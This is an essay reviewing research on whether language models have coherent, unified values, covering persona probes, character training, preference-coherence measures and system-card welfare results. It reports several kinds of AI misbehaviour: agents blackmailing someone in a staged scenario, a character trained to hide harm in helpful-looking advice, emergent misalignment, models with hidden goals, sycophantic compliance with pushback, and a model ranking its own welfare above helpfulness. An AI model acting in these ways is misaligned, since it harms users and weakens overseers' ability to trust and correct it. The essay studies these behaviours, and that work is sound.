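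The researcher then gave Gemma each task by itself, with no choice to make, and trained a probe on activations from the middle of the network. On new tasks, the probe's readings correlated at 0.86 with the fitted utilities. The probe identified the preferred task in 77% of pairs, compared with a ceiling of about 87% for a perfect probe because of noise in the utilities.

### Subject or value?

A probe could do this well without detecting value at all. Gemma prefers mathematics tasks, so a probe that detected only mathematics would give high readings to many of the tasks Gemma prefers. Training the probe on all but one topic and testing it on the topic left out lowered the correlation only slightly, to 0.82. But some descriptive features, such as being harmless or clearly specified, occur in every topic, so this check can't rule out that the probe detects those features instead of value.

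A better test keeps the task the same and changes what the model prefers. Adding "You hate cheese" to the prompt doesn't change the subject of a task about cheese, so a probe for subjects should give the same reading as before, while a probe for value should give a lower one.

| What the researcher tested | Correlation of the probe's readings with fitted utilities |
|---|---|
| New tasks, default role | 0.86 |
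| A topic left out of training | 0.82 |
| Prompts that state a new like or dislike | 0.63 |
| A practical Midwesterner | 0.74 |
| An aesthete who finds mathematics repulsive | 0.73 |
| A ruthless villain | 0.38 |
| A sadist | −0.16 |

The third row is the most informative because the utilities under those prompts correlated at only 0.11 with the default ones. A probe that still tracked Gemma's default preferences would have done very badly there. The probe's readings also followed small changes to the prompt. In one experiment, the researcher changed only the sentence about one interest in a ten-sentence biography. In 36 of 40 comparisons, the probe ranked the task that matched the interest first out of 50.

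The result for the sadist is what one would expect from a probe that had not adjusted to the role. However, in the full paper from the same project, *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) found a positive correlation of 0.24 for this character, whose utilities correlated at −0.15 with the default ones. They used different tasks and read the activations at a different token, so the result seems to depend on such details.

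To control for descriptive features, they also trained a second probe on embeddings from a separate text model, then had both probes score harmful and harmless answers. In the default role, both gave the harmful answers lower scores. Under the sadist prompt, the probe on Gemma's activations scored the harmful answers higher, but the text probe did not. This is good evidence that Gemma's probe captures more than the content of the conversation. But the reversal is fragile. The gap narrowed without reversing in their other model, Qwen 3.5 122B, and in both models when they applied the probe to the request instead of the answer.

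Even if a probe's output changes with the assigned role, the probe might not be measuring a preference. The network might represent what its character would like without using that representation to make choices, just as a reader can know that a novel's villain enjoys cruelty without enjoying it themselves.

### What an intervention adds

Researchers can test whether the choices respond to what the probe reads by changing the activations directly. In the post's experiment, the researcher added the probe's direction to Gemma's activations for one task in a pair and subtracted it from those for the other. This shifted choices by about 17 percentage points, but only on pairs where the choice was already close. A random direction had almost no effect.

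Gilg and colleagues got a much larger effect from the same model. The chance of choosing a task went from about 1% when they steered against it to 99% when they steered towards it, even if one task was harmful and the other was not. They intervened at an earlier layer than the one where the probe predicts best, which probably explains much of the increase. Gemma's choices can depend on activity along this direction.

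However, removing this direction from Gemma's activations left 98–99% of its choices unchanged, and removing a random direction changed more of them. The choices therefore don't require this direction, and other directions must carry enough of the same information. In Qwen, the probe predicted utilities even better than in Gemma, but pushing activations along its direction moved choices by only about 6 percentage points. That test used just ten pairs of tasks at each layer, so it is weak evidence about Qwen, but it leaves the strong causal result resting on a single model.

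### Do different characters use the same scale?

Gilg and colleagues compared the Assistant with six other characters, including a mathematician, a slacker and the sadist. They trained a probe on each character and tested it on each of the others. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted the tested character's utilities better than the training character's own utilities did. A probe trained on the Assistant therefore captures some information about the mathematician's preferences beyond those the two share.

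Pushing along the Assistant's direction also controlled the other six characters' choices, moving the average chance of picking a task from about 5% to 95%. In open conversation, pushing in the positive direction made the sadist's replies more evil, but the Assistant's replies stayed at the lowest score for evil. The direction therefore seems to represent something like "favoured by the current character".

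The representation Gilg and colleagues found might instead encode obedience to the role. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2025) found that obedience is part of what a role instruction produces. The study compared open models' activations when they expressed a value such as benevolence by default and when a prompt told them to prioritise it. The two patterns overlapped, and either could make a model express the value. But the part that appeared only with the prompt also made models follow instructions more closely in unrelated tasks such as translation. Obedience doesn't explain Gilg and colleagues' result, however, because they could make the sadist choose harmless tasks, against its instructions.

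A role also changes which things the network represents as good. *Persona Perspectives* (Kozlowski, Mintz and Lee, 2026) placed 9,493 common words on two scales built from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B, one from good to bad and one from liberal to conservative. With no role, a word's positions on the two scales were unrelated. When the prompt was "Respond as an American liberal Democrat", words nearer the liberal end were also nearer the good end, with a correlation of 0.75. With a conservative prompt the pattern reversed, with a correlation of 0.79 between conservative and good.

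They then trained probes to tell acceptable actions from unacceptable ones when the model had no assigned role. The probes remained accurate in both political roles on ordinary cases, such as lying to a supervisor about being ill. On contested cases, such as abortion and gun ownership, the probes' outputs changed with the role. They gave the typical action that conservatives would endorse a 3–21% probability of being acceptable under the liberal role and 67–97% under the conservative one, depending on the type of probe. This resembles Lee and colleagues' finding that roles change answers about authority and tradition more than answers about harm.

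### What a shared direction would show about unity

If characters share an evaluative direction, the network represents what the current character favours in the same way for every role. The characters still want different things, just as two people can use the word "good" in the same sense and disagree about everything they apply it to. A constructivist standpoint consists of particular judgments about what matters, so a shared way of representing value does not give the characters a shared standpoint.

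A stronger kind of unity would require a single agent behind all the roles, whose own preferences influenced those of each role. Gilg and colleagues tested whether the Assistant was this agent by checking whether their probes' predictions were biased towards the Assistant's preferences, after accounting for the character each probe was trained on and the one it was tested on. The bias towards the Assistant was no larger than the bias towards several other characters, and slightly smaller than the bias towards the mathematician. This is evidence against the Assistant being the underlying agent, but the test would not detect an agent whose preferences were unlike those of any of the seven characters.

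Even the shared direction may be limited to roles that a prompt creates. When the researchers trained Qwen to be a sadist, probes transferred poorly between this version and the default Assistant, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05. In Llama 3.1 8B, however, a probe trained on the ordinary assistant transferred to characters that other researchers had trained into the network.

If having a standpoint requires broadly consistent preferences, a character is a better candidate for having one than the network. The default Assistant ranks tasks in much the same order each time, but the same network can also produce characters with very different preferences, such as Sanders and Trump. Gilg and colleagues similarly argue that personas are more likely than models to have welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for them. Even a single character may not be fully consistent, since some models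 show a mixture of preference orderings when they have no assigned role.

A network's internal representations of good and bad may also not belong to any character. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, had models write about visits to two places with meaningless names such as "Zone K7". They then ran the same text through the models again while adding a positive or negative direction to the activations for one zone. In five of seven open models, this changed which zone the model later chose, although the text was identical in every condition. Gemma 3 27B, which Gilg and colleagues steered easily, was one of the two exceptions. The effect was about as large when the passages described another person's visit, so the models seem to have stored the value as a property of the place rather than as a record of how a particular visitor felt.

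*Do bots feel bad?* proposes changing the activations that represent a model's active persona to see whether the apparent signs of good and bad feeling change as well. If they did, that would be a reason to attribute them to the persona and not to the network.

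## Character training and the stability of values

If an assistant's preferences belong to its character, as the experiments on roles suggest, then developers largely decide what it prefers when they choose a character for it. Character training, which comes after the initial text-prediction stage, gives the assistant chosen traits and values. It makes models favour those traits more strongly and express them even under pressure to stop. In an informal 2026 test, however, character training usually made models' preferences between outcomes less firm. Other experiments show that training on one narrow subject can change a model's values on many others.

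### Three stages of training

Anthropic and OpenAI both train their assistants' characters but don't publish every detail. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training*. They trained 11 characters into each of three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B). Most are ways of talking, such as sarcastic, poetic or nonchalant. Three have more to do with values: the "flourishing" character puts the good of humanity first, the "loving" one cares for all living beings, and the "misaligned" one hides harm in advice that looks helpful.

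The researchers begin by writing a constitution, a list of about ten first-person statements. One of the humorous character's statements, for example, is that it is comfortable joking about its own imperfections.

Next, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The small model answers the same prompts without the constitution. A method called direct preference optimization then trains the small model to favour the teacher's answers over its own. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with this score for an answer y to a prompt x:

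$$s_y=\beta\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here π is the probability the small model gives to the whole answer, after and before training, and β is a constant the researchers set to 0.1. Training widens the gap between the teacher's score and the small model's, so the small model learns to imitate the character without seeing the list.

In the last stage, the small model produces its own training text. It answers ten prompts about itself, including a request for a long encyclopedia-style biography, 1,000 times each. It also holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. Training on these 12,000 texts should add details of the character that the list leaves out. In one of the texts, for example, a nonchalant Llama said that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

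Maiya and colleagues describe the result as a change more in manner than in content. When they asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama refused in one sentence. The sarcastic, caring and poetic versions also refused, but the sarcastic one joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the poetic one compared the body to a river carving stone.

### Choosing between traits

The researchers tested each model's preferences among about 150 traits. Each prompt named two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and told the model to adopt one without saying which. The model then answered a real user's message, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the answer showed. They used 25,000 of these judgments to calculate an Elo score for each trait, much as Wang and colleagues did for types of question.

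Before training, the three models preferred different traits. Qwen tended to be methodical and formal, Llama tended to be colloquial, and Gemma's highest-scoring trait was "anxious". The rank correlation between two models' scores averaged 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. Each model's scores also became much more spread out, which means its preferences became stronger.

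Training also suppressed the opposites of the desired traits, although the constitutions mostly describe what the character should be like. The flourishing and loving versions of Llama both became less likely to choose arrogance, and the misaligned version became more argumentative and less remorseful. Maiya and colleagues conclude that the models learned the spirit of each constitution as well as its wording.

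The rise in agreement is less surprising given that all three models imitated the same teacher following the same list. The teacher was also the judge, and the researchers acknowledge that this kind of evaluation may be circular. The models also never stated which option they chose, so the test can't distinguish a choice from a habit. For example, a model that sounds gentle regardless of the options will appear to choose the gentler one every time.

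These results also don't show that the models' preferences are transitive. Suppose a model always prefers gentle to playful, playful to formal and formal to gentle, and prefers all three to arrogant. The first three traits would get the same score and arrogant a far lower one, so the scores would be widely spread despite the cycle. The 150 traits form 11,175 pairs, so the average pair received only about two judgments, too few to detect such cycles reliably. The results show stronger and more similar preferences among traits, which a model could have without ranking the traits consistently.

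### Staying in character

To test whether the models were doing more than playing a role, Maiya and colleagues tried to make them drop their characters. They added one of eight instructions to each of 500 prompts, for example asking the model to ignore any role-play and answer in a way true to its "real identity". They then used a separate classifier to predict which of the 11 characters each answer came from.

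Characters set by a system prompt were the easiest to break, and the models often reverted to sounding like ordinary assistants. Steering the network's activations towards a trait held up much better in Llama and Gemma, but poorly in Qwen. Character training had the highest average score across the models.

The comparison with system prompts is uneven because only a prompted model has an earlier instruction for the request to drop the role to cancel. A prompted model that drops the role is following the later instruction. The test is therefore good evidence that training changed the default character, which was the researchers' main claim, but it does not show that the trained character would resist persuasion about its values.

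In another test, the original model wrote the first reply in its usual style, and the trained model had to write the next one after the user said "Tell me more". The table compares the classifier's F1 score, which is 1 if it recognises every character perfectly, for models that had only imitated the teacher and models that had also trained on their own writing. The last two columns show how often GLM 4.5 Air judged the fully trained model's answers more coherent than those from the other methods.

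| Model | Character recognised in the second reply (imitation only → full training) | More coherent than system prompt | More coherent than steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 → 0.95 | 89.2% | 78.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 → 0.86 | 93.4% | 94.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 → 0.95 | 56.5% | 82.1% |

"Coherent" here means that an answer makes sense and fits its prompt. Steered answers sometimes turned into exaggerated nonsense, which is a different problem from having conflicting preferences. The classifier detects a style, and a model could sound loving in every reply while ranking outcomes inconsistently.

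Some of the training changed more than style. The misaligned version of Llama scored 41.9% on a multiple-choice science test, down from 59.2%, whereas the loving version scored 58.4%. The researchers suspect that the misaligned version did worse because its constitution calls for subtly wrong information, and the imitation stage included many examples of it.

### Firmer about traits, less firm about outcomes

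A research note, Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, applies Mazeika and colleagues' method to Maiya and colleagues' models before and after training. It also covers models that other researchers trained to have hidden goals or to give harmful advice. The measure is

$$D=\text{average of }\,|2P(x\succ y)-1|$$

where P comes from the fitted Thurstone model. D is 0 if every choice is fifty-fifty and 1 if every choice is certain. Arcadia Alignment calls this preference coherence, and it fell significantly in almost every model in the set. The same kind of training can therefore make a model more opinionated about traits and less decisive about outcomes.

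D partly measures coherence, because it is calculated from the fitted scale and not directly from the answers. If a model always chose x over y, y over z and z over x, the Bradley-Terry formula would give all three options the same score and D would be 0, even though the model never changed its answers. Contradictions lower D less under Thurstone's model, but they still lower it. Indifference and a habit of picking the first option also lower D. A fall in D therefore shows that some kind of order has weakened, but not whether the model's choices have become more contradictory or just more indifferent.

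Commenters on the note disputed much of its other evidence that the models were damaged. One pointed out that a model trained to be poetic or humorous would naturally follow precise instructions less well, but thought the fall in decisiveness might reflect something real. A developer of the models with hidden goals said that their broken reasoning probably came from a training format that contained no reasoning.

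Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found similar losses with a different kind of training. They trained models on invented documents, such as news articles and evaluation reports, that described an AI with a certain disposition, such as concern for animal welfare or a tendency to promote itself. They either trained the finished assistant on the documents or used a method they call grafting, in which they train the network as it was before assistant training and add the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant.

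| Model | D before training (× 100) | After training the finished assistant | After grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 65.3 | 33.4 | 44.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.8 | 41.6 | 73.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67.7 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

The first two rows are averages over four dispositions, and the third comes from a single training run on animal welfare. If all choices were equally firm, Qwen's score of 65.3 would mean picking the preferred outcome about 83% of the time, and a score of 33.4 would mean about 67%.

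The fall seems to be a side effect rather than the result of reasoning. Training the finished Qwen on these documents also raised the probability it gave to Harry Potter being real from 1% to 55%. Grafting did much less damage of both kinds, and in OLMo 3 32B it did not lower D. This may be partly because grafting has a weaker effect overall, since the grafted Llama also showed the intended dispositions much less. Even so, a model can acquire new values without losing most of its decisiveness.

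Assistant training probably creates much of that decisiveness. The released version of Qwen3 14B scored 65.3, but an assistant that Nutter and colleagues trained from the same base network on 200,000 examples scored only 18. They had also trained the network on some extra general text, so the two models differ in more than their assistant training.

### What Anthropic measures in its own models

The models in these experiments are mostly small, or have unusual training. Evidence on the characters that millions of people use comes mainly from system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes a test in which the model chose between pairs of tasks. Its strongest preference was against harmful tasks, such as designing a deadly virus. It had a weaker preference for freedom to choose what to write, and a weak one for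 easier tasks over harder ones. Doing nothing was also an option, and its score serves as a zero point, since the model would rather skip any task that scores lower.

Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview has one section on task preferences and another on trade-offs between the model's welfare and its trained values. According to *Task Preferences*, an online summary of the card, the preference test covered 3,600 artificial tasks. A task's helpfulness, harmlessness and difficulty best predicted models' choices. Of the models compared, Mythos Preview had the strongest preference for difficult tasks and was the first with a statistically significant preference for tasks that let it work independently.

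In less than a year, Anthropic's models kept their aversion to harm, but their weak preference for easy tasks became a preference for hard ones. Some of this difference may come from the tests, which used different tasks. The models are also different networks, so a change from one to the next does not mean that any single model's preferences are unstable. The change suggests that developers hold some of an assistant's values fixed between versions while others change, whether intentionally or not.

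The trade-offs are more informative about priorities. According to the summary's overview page, *Claude Mythos Preview*, Mythos Preview chose measures to improve its own welfare over a small amount of helpfulness 83% of the time, but over a small amount of harmlessness only 12% of the time. These figures fit a ranking of harmlessness first, welfare second and helpfulness third. However, they can't rule out a cycle in which the model prefers helpfulness to harmlessness, because that would require comparing those two directly.

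By June 2026 the priorities had changed again. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 was somewhat more willing than earlier models to put helpfulness ahead of its own circumstances, and that it liked creative and narrative tasks more than Claude Opus 4.8 did. It was also unusually sceptical of its self-reports and repeatedly asked the researchers to check them against evidence from inside the network. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the welfare assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, the latest model in the series, "contained few surprises".

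When a developer trains a model's character and then asks about its preferences, the answers may only reflect that training. Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 3*, argues that Claude Opus 4.7 answered questions about its welfare as if it had been trained on how to answer them. Anthropic has looked for signs that such training does not fully explain a model's answers. According to the summary's page on welfare, *Section 5*, the signs for Mythos Preview included less formulaic answers, greater resistance to nudging, and a correlation between the preferences it expressed and representations of emotion inside the network. The correlation makes it less likely that the model was just repeating learned answers, but training could also have shaped the representations.

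Some of a model's views about itself still depend on what it has just read. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, reports that Claude Opus 5 put the chance that it deserves moral consideration at 41%, but at only 15–35% after it had access to its draft system card and internal documents. Mowshowitz suspects that the documents were slanted toward a lower estimate, though they might have given the model good reasons to revise it.

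### A constitution that gives reasons

Anthropic has also changed how it writes down the values it wants its models to have. Its 2023 constitution consisted largely of instructions to choose whichever of two answers better met some standard. Maiya and colleagues turned this kind of list into first-person statements about character. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution explains why Claude should act in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

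Explanations could make values more coherent by giving a model something to reason from when two of them conflict or when a case is new. Nobody outside the company can compare two versions of Claude that differ only in this respect, but there is some evidence from an open model with 120 billion parameters. Cho and colleagues trained one version of it on documents about a constitution before its assistant training, and a control version on general text. They then put both in a staged scenario in which an AI agent can blackmail someone. Nutter and colleagues repeated the scenario after each later stage of training:

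| Stage | Blackmail rate with constitution documents | Blackmail rate of control |
|---|---|---|
| Before assistant training | 0% | 19% |
| After training on sample conversations | 31.5% | 37% |
| After reinforcement learning | 32.5% | 45% |

The documents mention principles but not this scenario, so the effect at the first stage is evidence that the values generalised. But most of the effect disappeared during assistant training. With 400 attempts per model, the gap at the second stage could easily be chance, while the gap at the third is unlikely to be.

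Preferences also became slightly less decisive. After training on sample conversations, D was 57 for the version with constitution documents and 62 for the control. This difference is small compared with the decisiveness lost when finished assistants were trained, but in this one case teaching a model principles did not make its choices between outcomes firmer.

### Narrow training with broad effects

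*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) showed that fine-tuning a model on narrowly harmful data can make it behave badly on subjects the data never mentioned. Nutter and colleagues reproduced this in Qwen3 14B by fine-tuning it on conversations containing either bad medical advice or risky financial advice. They then asked eight harmless questions 100 times each and had another model rate every answer. They counted an answer as misaligned if it scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment but above 50 for making sense. Averaged over three training runs for each dataset, 15.0% of answers were misaligned after training on the medical data and 17.0% after training on the financial data.

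The result suggests that a model's values are connected, since training on bad medical advice would otherwise damage only its standards for medical advice. Citing earlier work, the researchers attribute the spread to the model's persona. Training can make dangerous medical advice more likely by teaching the model to be careless about medicine alone, or by making it more like a character who doesn't mind causing harm. The second change affects every subject, because such a character would give bad answers to other questions too. A benign form of the same effect may have suppressed arrogance in the loving models.

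The connection seems to exist before assistant training. Nutter and colleagues trained the base network on the same conversations and added the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant. At normal strength, these caused almost no misalignment. However, 15.8% of answers were misaligned when the researchers multiplied the medical changes by 3, and 12.2% when they multiplied the financial changes by 2.5. The answers still mostly made sense. The researchers conclude that the base network already contains what it needs to generalise in this way. It probably learned which traits go together from human writing, where someone who knowingly gives dangerous advice tends to have other faults. A model can learn this association without treating one value as a reason for another.

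The same experiments show that a model's whole set of values can change easily. A developer who tries to change one value may change many, and training data that nobody intended as moral instruction can also change a model's values. Connected values are therefore not necessarily stable, because a change to one can spread to the others.

The training also did not simply replace one set of values with its opposite, since more than 80% of the answers did not count as misaligned. If training reversed every preference, each P would become 1 − P and decisiveness (D) would stay the same. Arcadia Alignment found that D fell in emergently misaligned models across a range of sizes, with smaller falls in weaker models, which were less decisive to begin with.

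A mixture of characters would produce a fall like this. Suppose a harmful character gives 15% of the answers, the ordinary assistant gives the rest, and the two always choose opposite outcomes from a particular pair. The pooled answers then favour one outcome 85% of the time, and |2P − 1| for that pair falls from 1 to 0.7. General damage from fine-tuning would also lower D, and the fall in models with harmless characters suggests that such damage is at least part of the explanation. Fitting several orderings to these models' answers, as Chawla and colleagues did for ordinary models, could help to distinguish a mixture of characters from general damage.

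### Training for consistency

Developers can train models directly to make coherent choices. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of small models across 20 subjects, separates a model's beliefs from its goals much as the diagnosis experiments do. The researchers first ask for the model's estimate from the evidence alone, then keep the evidence fixed while changing the stakes and their wording. A coherent model should keep the same estimate throughout and change its decision when the stakes change, but not when only the wording does. Fine-tuning on these problems made the models substantially more coherent, and the improvement carried over to new subjects and to new descriptions of the same stakes.

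The prompts supply the costs and benefits, so this training teaches a model to apply goals consistently without giving it any goals of its own. Character training does give a model traits and values, but it doesn't check whether the model's choices are consistent with each other. A developer could combine the two, but the studies described here don't test this.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that coherence improves with scale and with explicit training, but accepts that personas still drift in long interactions. One of its examples is training that rewards a model for behaving the same way when prompts differ only in an irrelevant cue. Such consistency is close to a direct definition of stability, but the training applies to whatever the model already tends to do, so it can reinforce harmful traits as well as good ones.

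## What consistency measurements can show about a unified evaluative standpoint

Developers can train a model to be consistent, so consistency alone doesn't show that the model has a point of view. People who argue that a model has a standpoint usually start by showing that a utility function fits its consistent choices. They then infer that the model has values that produce those choices and, because the values form a single ranking, that it has one evaluative standpoint. Only the step from consistent choices to a utility function is secure, and it reveals very little about the model. Inferring from unstable answers that a model has no standpoint is at least as unreliable.

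### The price of a utility function

Anyone can build a utility function from complete and transitive choices over a finite list of outcomes by ranking the outcomes and numbering them from the bottom. Ajayi and colleagues credit Isaacs (2014), in *Duty and knowledge*, with the point that such representations are easy to construct. They also write that one can always fit a utility function to a set of pairwise choices, which is too strong, since no utility function fits a cycle. That claim holds only if the theorist may redescribe the options, so that "the park when the alternative is mosquito nets" and "the park when the alternative is a library" count as different outcomes. Redescribing options this way removes every cycle, but it also makes the test impossible to fail.

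When the researcher fixes the outcomes in advance, transitivity is a demanding condition. With n options and a firm choice in every pair, there are 2^(n(n−1)/2) possible sets of answers, of which only n! are transitive. That is 75% of them for three options, 12% for five, and about one in ten million for ten. The low cycle rates that Mazeika and colleagues found are therefore a real discovery about large models. Once the options are ordered, it is always possible to assign them numbers that match the order, so being able to do so is not a further discovery.

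The numbers also don't show how the chooser decides. Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, point out that one can represent a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, exchanges his beliefs and desires for Moriarty's but keeps his old preferences. The same utility function still fits those preferences, although it no longer describes what Holmes believes or wants. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, note that even an agent that does nothing maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to doing nothing and 0 to everything else.

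Tests with lotteries require more than a consistent ranking of outcomes, but different processes can still produce the same choices. *Realism and representations in decision theory* replaces ordinary probabilities p with other numbers, such as 9p + 1, that could generate the same preferences under a different rule. For example, a chooser that subtracted 1 and divided by 9 before averaging utilities would rank every gamble the same way. A language model that values lotteries at their expected utility might be averaging utilities, doing arithmetic with the probabilities in the prompt, or imitating how careful people write about gambles. Choices alone can't distinguish these processes, but steering experiments like those on Gemma 3 27B can help.

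If utility is defined as whatever an agent's choices reveal, it matches those choices by definition. Meacham and Weisberg object that utility would then include every impulse, bias and habit, and would no longer represent what the agent values. This objection applies to language models because a utility scale fitted to a model's answers reflects anything that makes one answer more probable than another, such as a familiar phrase or a topic that training taught the model to avoid.

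### Other explanations of consistent answers

A model that had only learned what most people would say could pass many of these tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that larger models closely match people's aggregate choices in the Moral Machine dilemmas but express them in an exaggerated, almost deterministic form. A model that always gives the majority answer could easily produce this pattern. If 65% of people would save the child, it would save the child every time. Its choices would also be transitive as long as the majorities didn't form a cycle.

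Ajayi and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind, saying that models have "inherited distributional regularity" instead of coherent valuation. This fits the convergence of models from different companies, but it fits preferences among tasks less well, since human writing contains little about whether an AI would rather troubleshoot a printer or recommend a restaurant. However, Wang and colleagues did not offer the same choices to people, so it is unclear how far the models' preferences differ from human ones.

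An inherited value can still be the model's own, depending on what the model does with it now. Someone who inherits a rule against lying can apply it to a new case, notice that it conflicts with kindness, and qualify it. A model that only summarizes what people say about lying might produce the same sentences without any of those judgments influencing the others.

Consistency can also come from a trained style of answering. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model on moral argument, with rewards from the model itself. It then tested the model on ambiguous moral scenarios and requests for personal advice.

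| Behaviour | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Model sides with the narrator, whichever party narrates | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Model accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |

After training, the model sided with whoever told the story almost as often as before, and it accepted the user's framing slightly more often. A study that only swapped the options would have missed this and found a much more stable moral outlook. The model also recognised ambiguity a little more often (19.1% of the time, up from 16.0%), so training hadn't made it overlook hard cases. Training had taught it to commit to an answer, which is only part of having a stable judgment.

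A third possibility is that the consistency belongs to one character among the many that a network can produce. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models tended to prefer the name of whichever model they currently identified as. If a prompt can reverse this preference by giving the model a different name, a survey under either name could find a stable ranking. The researchers acknowledge that their main studies don't clearly separate a preference inherent in the model from a role assigned by the prompt. A constant rule, such as "favour whatever I am", might produce both rankings without giving the characters a shared point of view.

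All three explanations could be true at once. A developer might train a character whose values come mostly from public opinion, and the character might also have a standpoint. But evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely when the first is true. Summaries of opinion, trained styles and well-defined characters would all produce transitive choices, so transitive choices do little to show that a model has a standpoint as well.

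### Ann takes the survey

Street's character Ann, who values counting blades of grass above everything else, would do very well on a test of consistent preferences. She would rank owning a calculator low, and her preferences would never form a cycle. A survey would record this ranking accurately, but it would not show that she has a reason to buy a calculator, which would help her count.

A standpoint therefore needs more structure than a ranking has. Some judgments commit the valuer to others. For example, someone who thinks all cruelty is wrong is committed to thinking a cruel dogfight is wrong. Someone who values an end has a reason to take the means to it, and someone who notices a conflict between two of their judgments has to give up at least one. Preference tests can find a perfectly consistent ranking without testing for any of these relations, though a few studies come closer to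 doing so.

### Do a model's judgments commit it to others?

Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, looked for contradictions between judgments instead of cycles between outcomes. They had three small open models answer moral questions from the standpoint of deontology (which judges acts by rules), utilitarianism (by consequences) or virtue ethics (by character). For each scenario and school, each model answered three differently framed versions of the question. The researchers translated the answers into a logic with symbols for what is obligatory, permissible and forbidden, then compared them in pairs. For example, an answer that forbids lying to protect a friend contradicts one that permits it.

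The share of contradictory pairs ranged from almost none to 78%, depending on the school and the scenario. This is the right kind of test for commitment, because it checks what would follow if the model were committed to its answer. But three answers give only three pairs, so the rate for any single scenario is imprecise. AI agents did part of the translation, with human annotators, and a translation mistake would look like a contradiction in the model. The versions of a question also introduced slightly different moral tensions, some of which might justify a different answer.

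The prompts also assigned the school of thought. A model that contradicts itself when answering as a deontologist may be bad at playing one, as a utilitarian philosopher might be, and could still have steady commitments of its own.

### Taking the means

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models value a situation in line with what it is likely to lead to. This is a judgment about means, but the models only had to state it, not act on it. Zhou and Ackerman tested whether models would act on their preferences by letting them bring about a preferred outcome only by writing well. The models did not reliably write better for outcomes they preferred.

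However, their test doesn't match Street's requirement. A model that prefers a world with more pandas has compared two worlds. It hasn't judged that it has conclusive reason to save pandas, which is the kind of judgment that would make it so strange to refuse the means. A conscientious translator might think one client's cause much better than another's and still believe that both deserve the same care. If a model saw its job this way, the quality of its work wouldn't depend on which outcomes it preferred, and its values would still be coherent.

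To close the gap, researchers could first ask the model whether the sponsor's promise gives it a reason to write better. If it said yes and then wrote no better, it would have failed by its own standards. If it said no, the unchanged quality would be consistent with its judgment.

### Revision after a conflict

The most direct test of a standpoint would be to show a model two of its own judgments that are inconsistent and let it revise them. Street's account predicts that the model will keep the judgment that it holds more firmly and that more of its other judgments depend on. It should keep the same one regardless of which appears first, and related judgments should then change to match.

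Such an experiment needs a control, because a model that drops a judgment when told that it conflicts with another may simply be complying. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) reports that models comply with pushback on moral judgments whether the pushback is right or wrong. As a control, researchers could present two compatible judgments and insist that they conflict. A model with a unified standpoint should defend both judgments, while a merely agreeable model would revise one as readily as it did when the conflict was real.

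In Yamin and colleagues' diagnosis experiments, a model's decisions fit a single set of costs better when the prompt included the model's own probability estimate. Models can therefore make more consistent decisions when given one of their earlier judgments. The experiments did not test whether models notice a conflict, because the estimate did not contradict anything.

Even a well-reasoned revision would normally be lost when the conversation ends, unless software carries the text over or a developer trains on it. People also forget conclusions they reach through reflection, but they usually remember some of them for longer. A model's revision would therefore be better evidence about the character in that conversation than about the network used in every conversation.

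### What an unstable answer might mean

A changed answer is weak evidence that a model lacks a unified evaluative standpoint. The model may be indifferent, or nearly indifferent, between the options. Ajayi and colleagues accept that models may be unable to distinguish some neighbouring tiers on their ladders, in which case a reversal reflects the test and not the model's values. The model may also have misread the question, for example by answering "disagree" to a statement because it disapproves of the act described. And a story told by the other party may contain different evidence. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found the most reversals in morally ambiguous cases, where any of these factors would have the largest effect.

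Sometimes a person is right not to have a settled ranking of her options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to stay in a democracy where she is at severe risk of poverty or move to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may have a gap in her preferences, which a forced choice would hide.

The standard objection is that someone could exploit her. Suppose she prefers staying with a small grant to staying without one, but can't rank either against leaving. She could swap staying with the grant for leaving, then leaving for staying without the grant, and end up with something she likes less than what she had. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues endorse a reply from recent work by Thornley and Petersen, which is that she can refuse any offer that is worse than an option she has already turned down. Since she turned down staying with the grant in the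 first swap, she would refuse the second.

With this rule, her choice between leaving and staying without the grant depends on what she was offered earlier. A researcher who asked her the same question after different earlier offers would see an unstable preference, although she was following a sensible policy throughout. Surveys of language models mostly start a fresh conversation for every question, so they can't show whether a model has such a policy.

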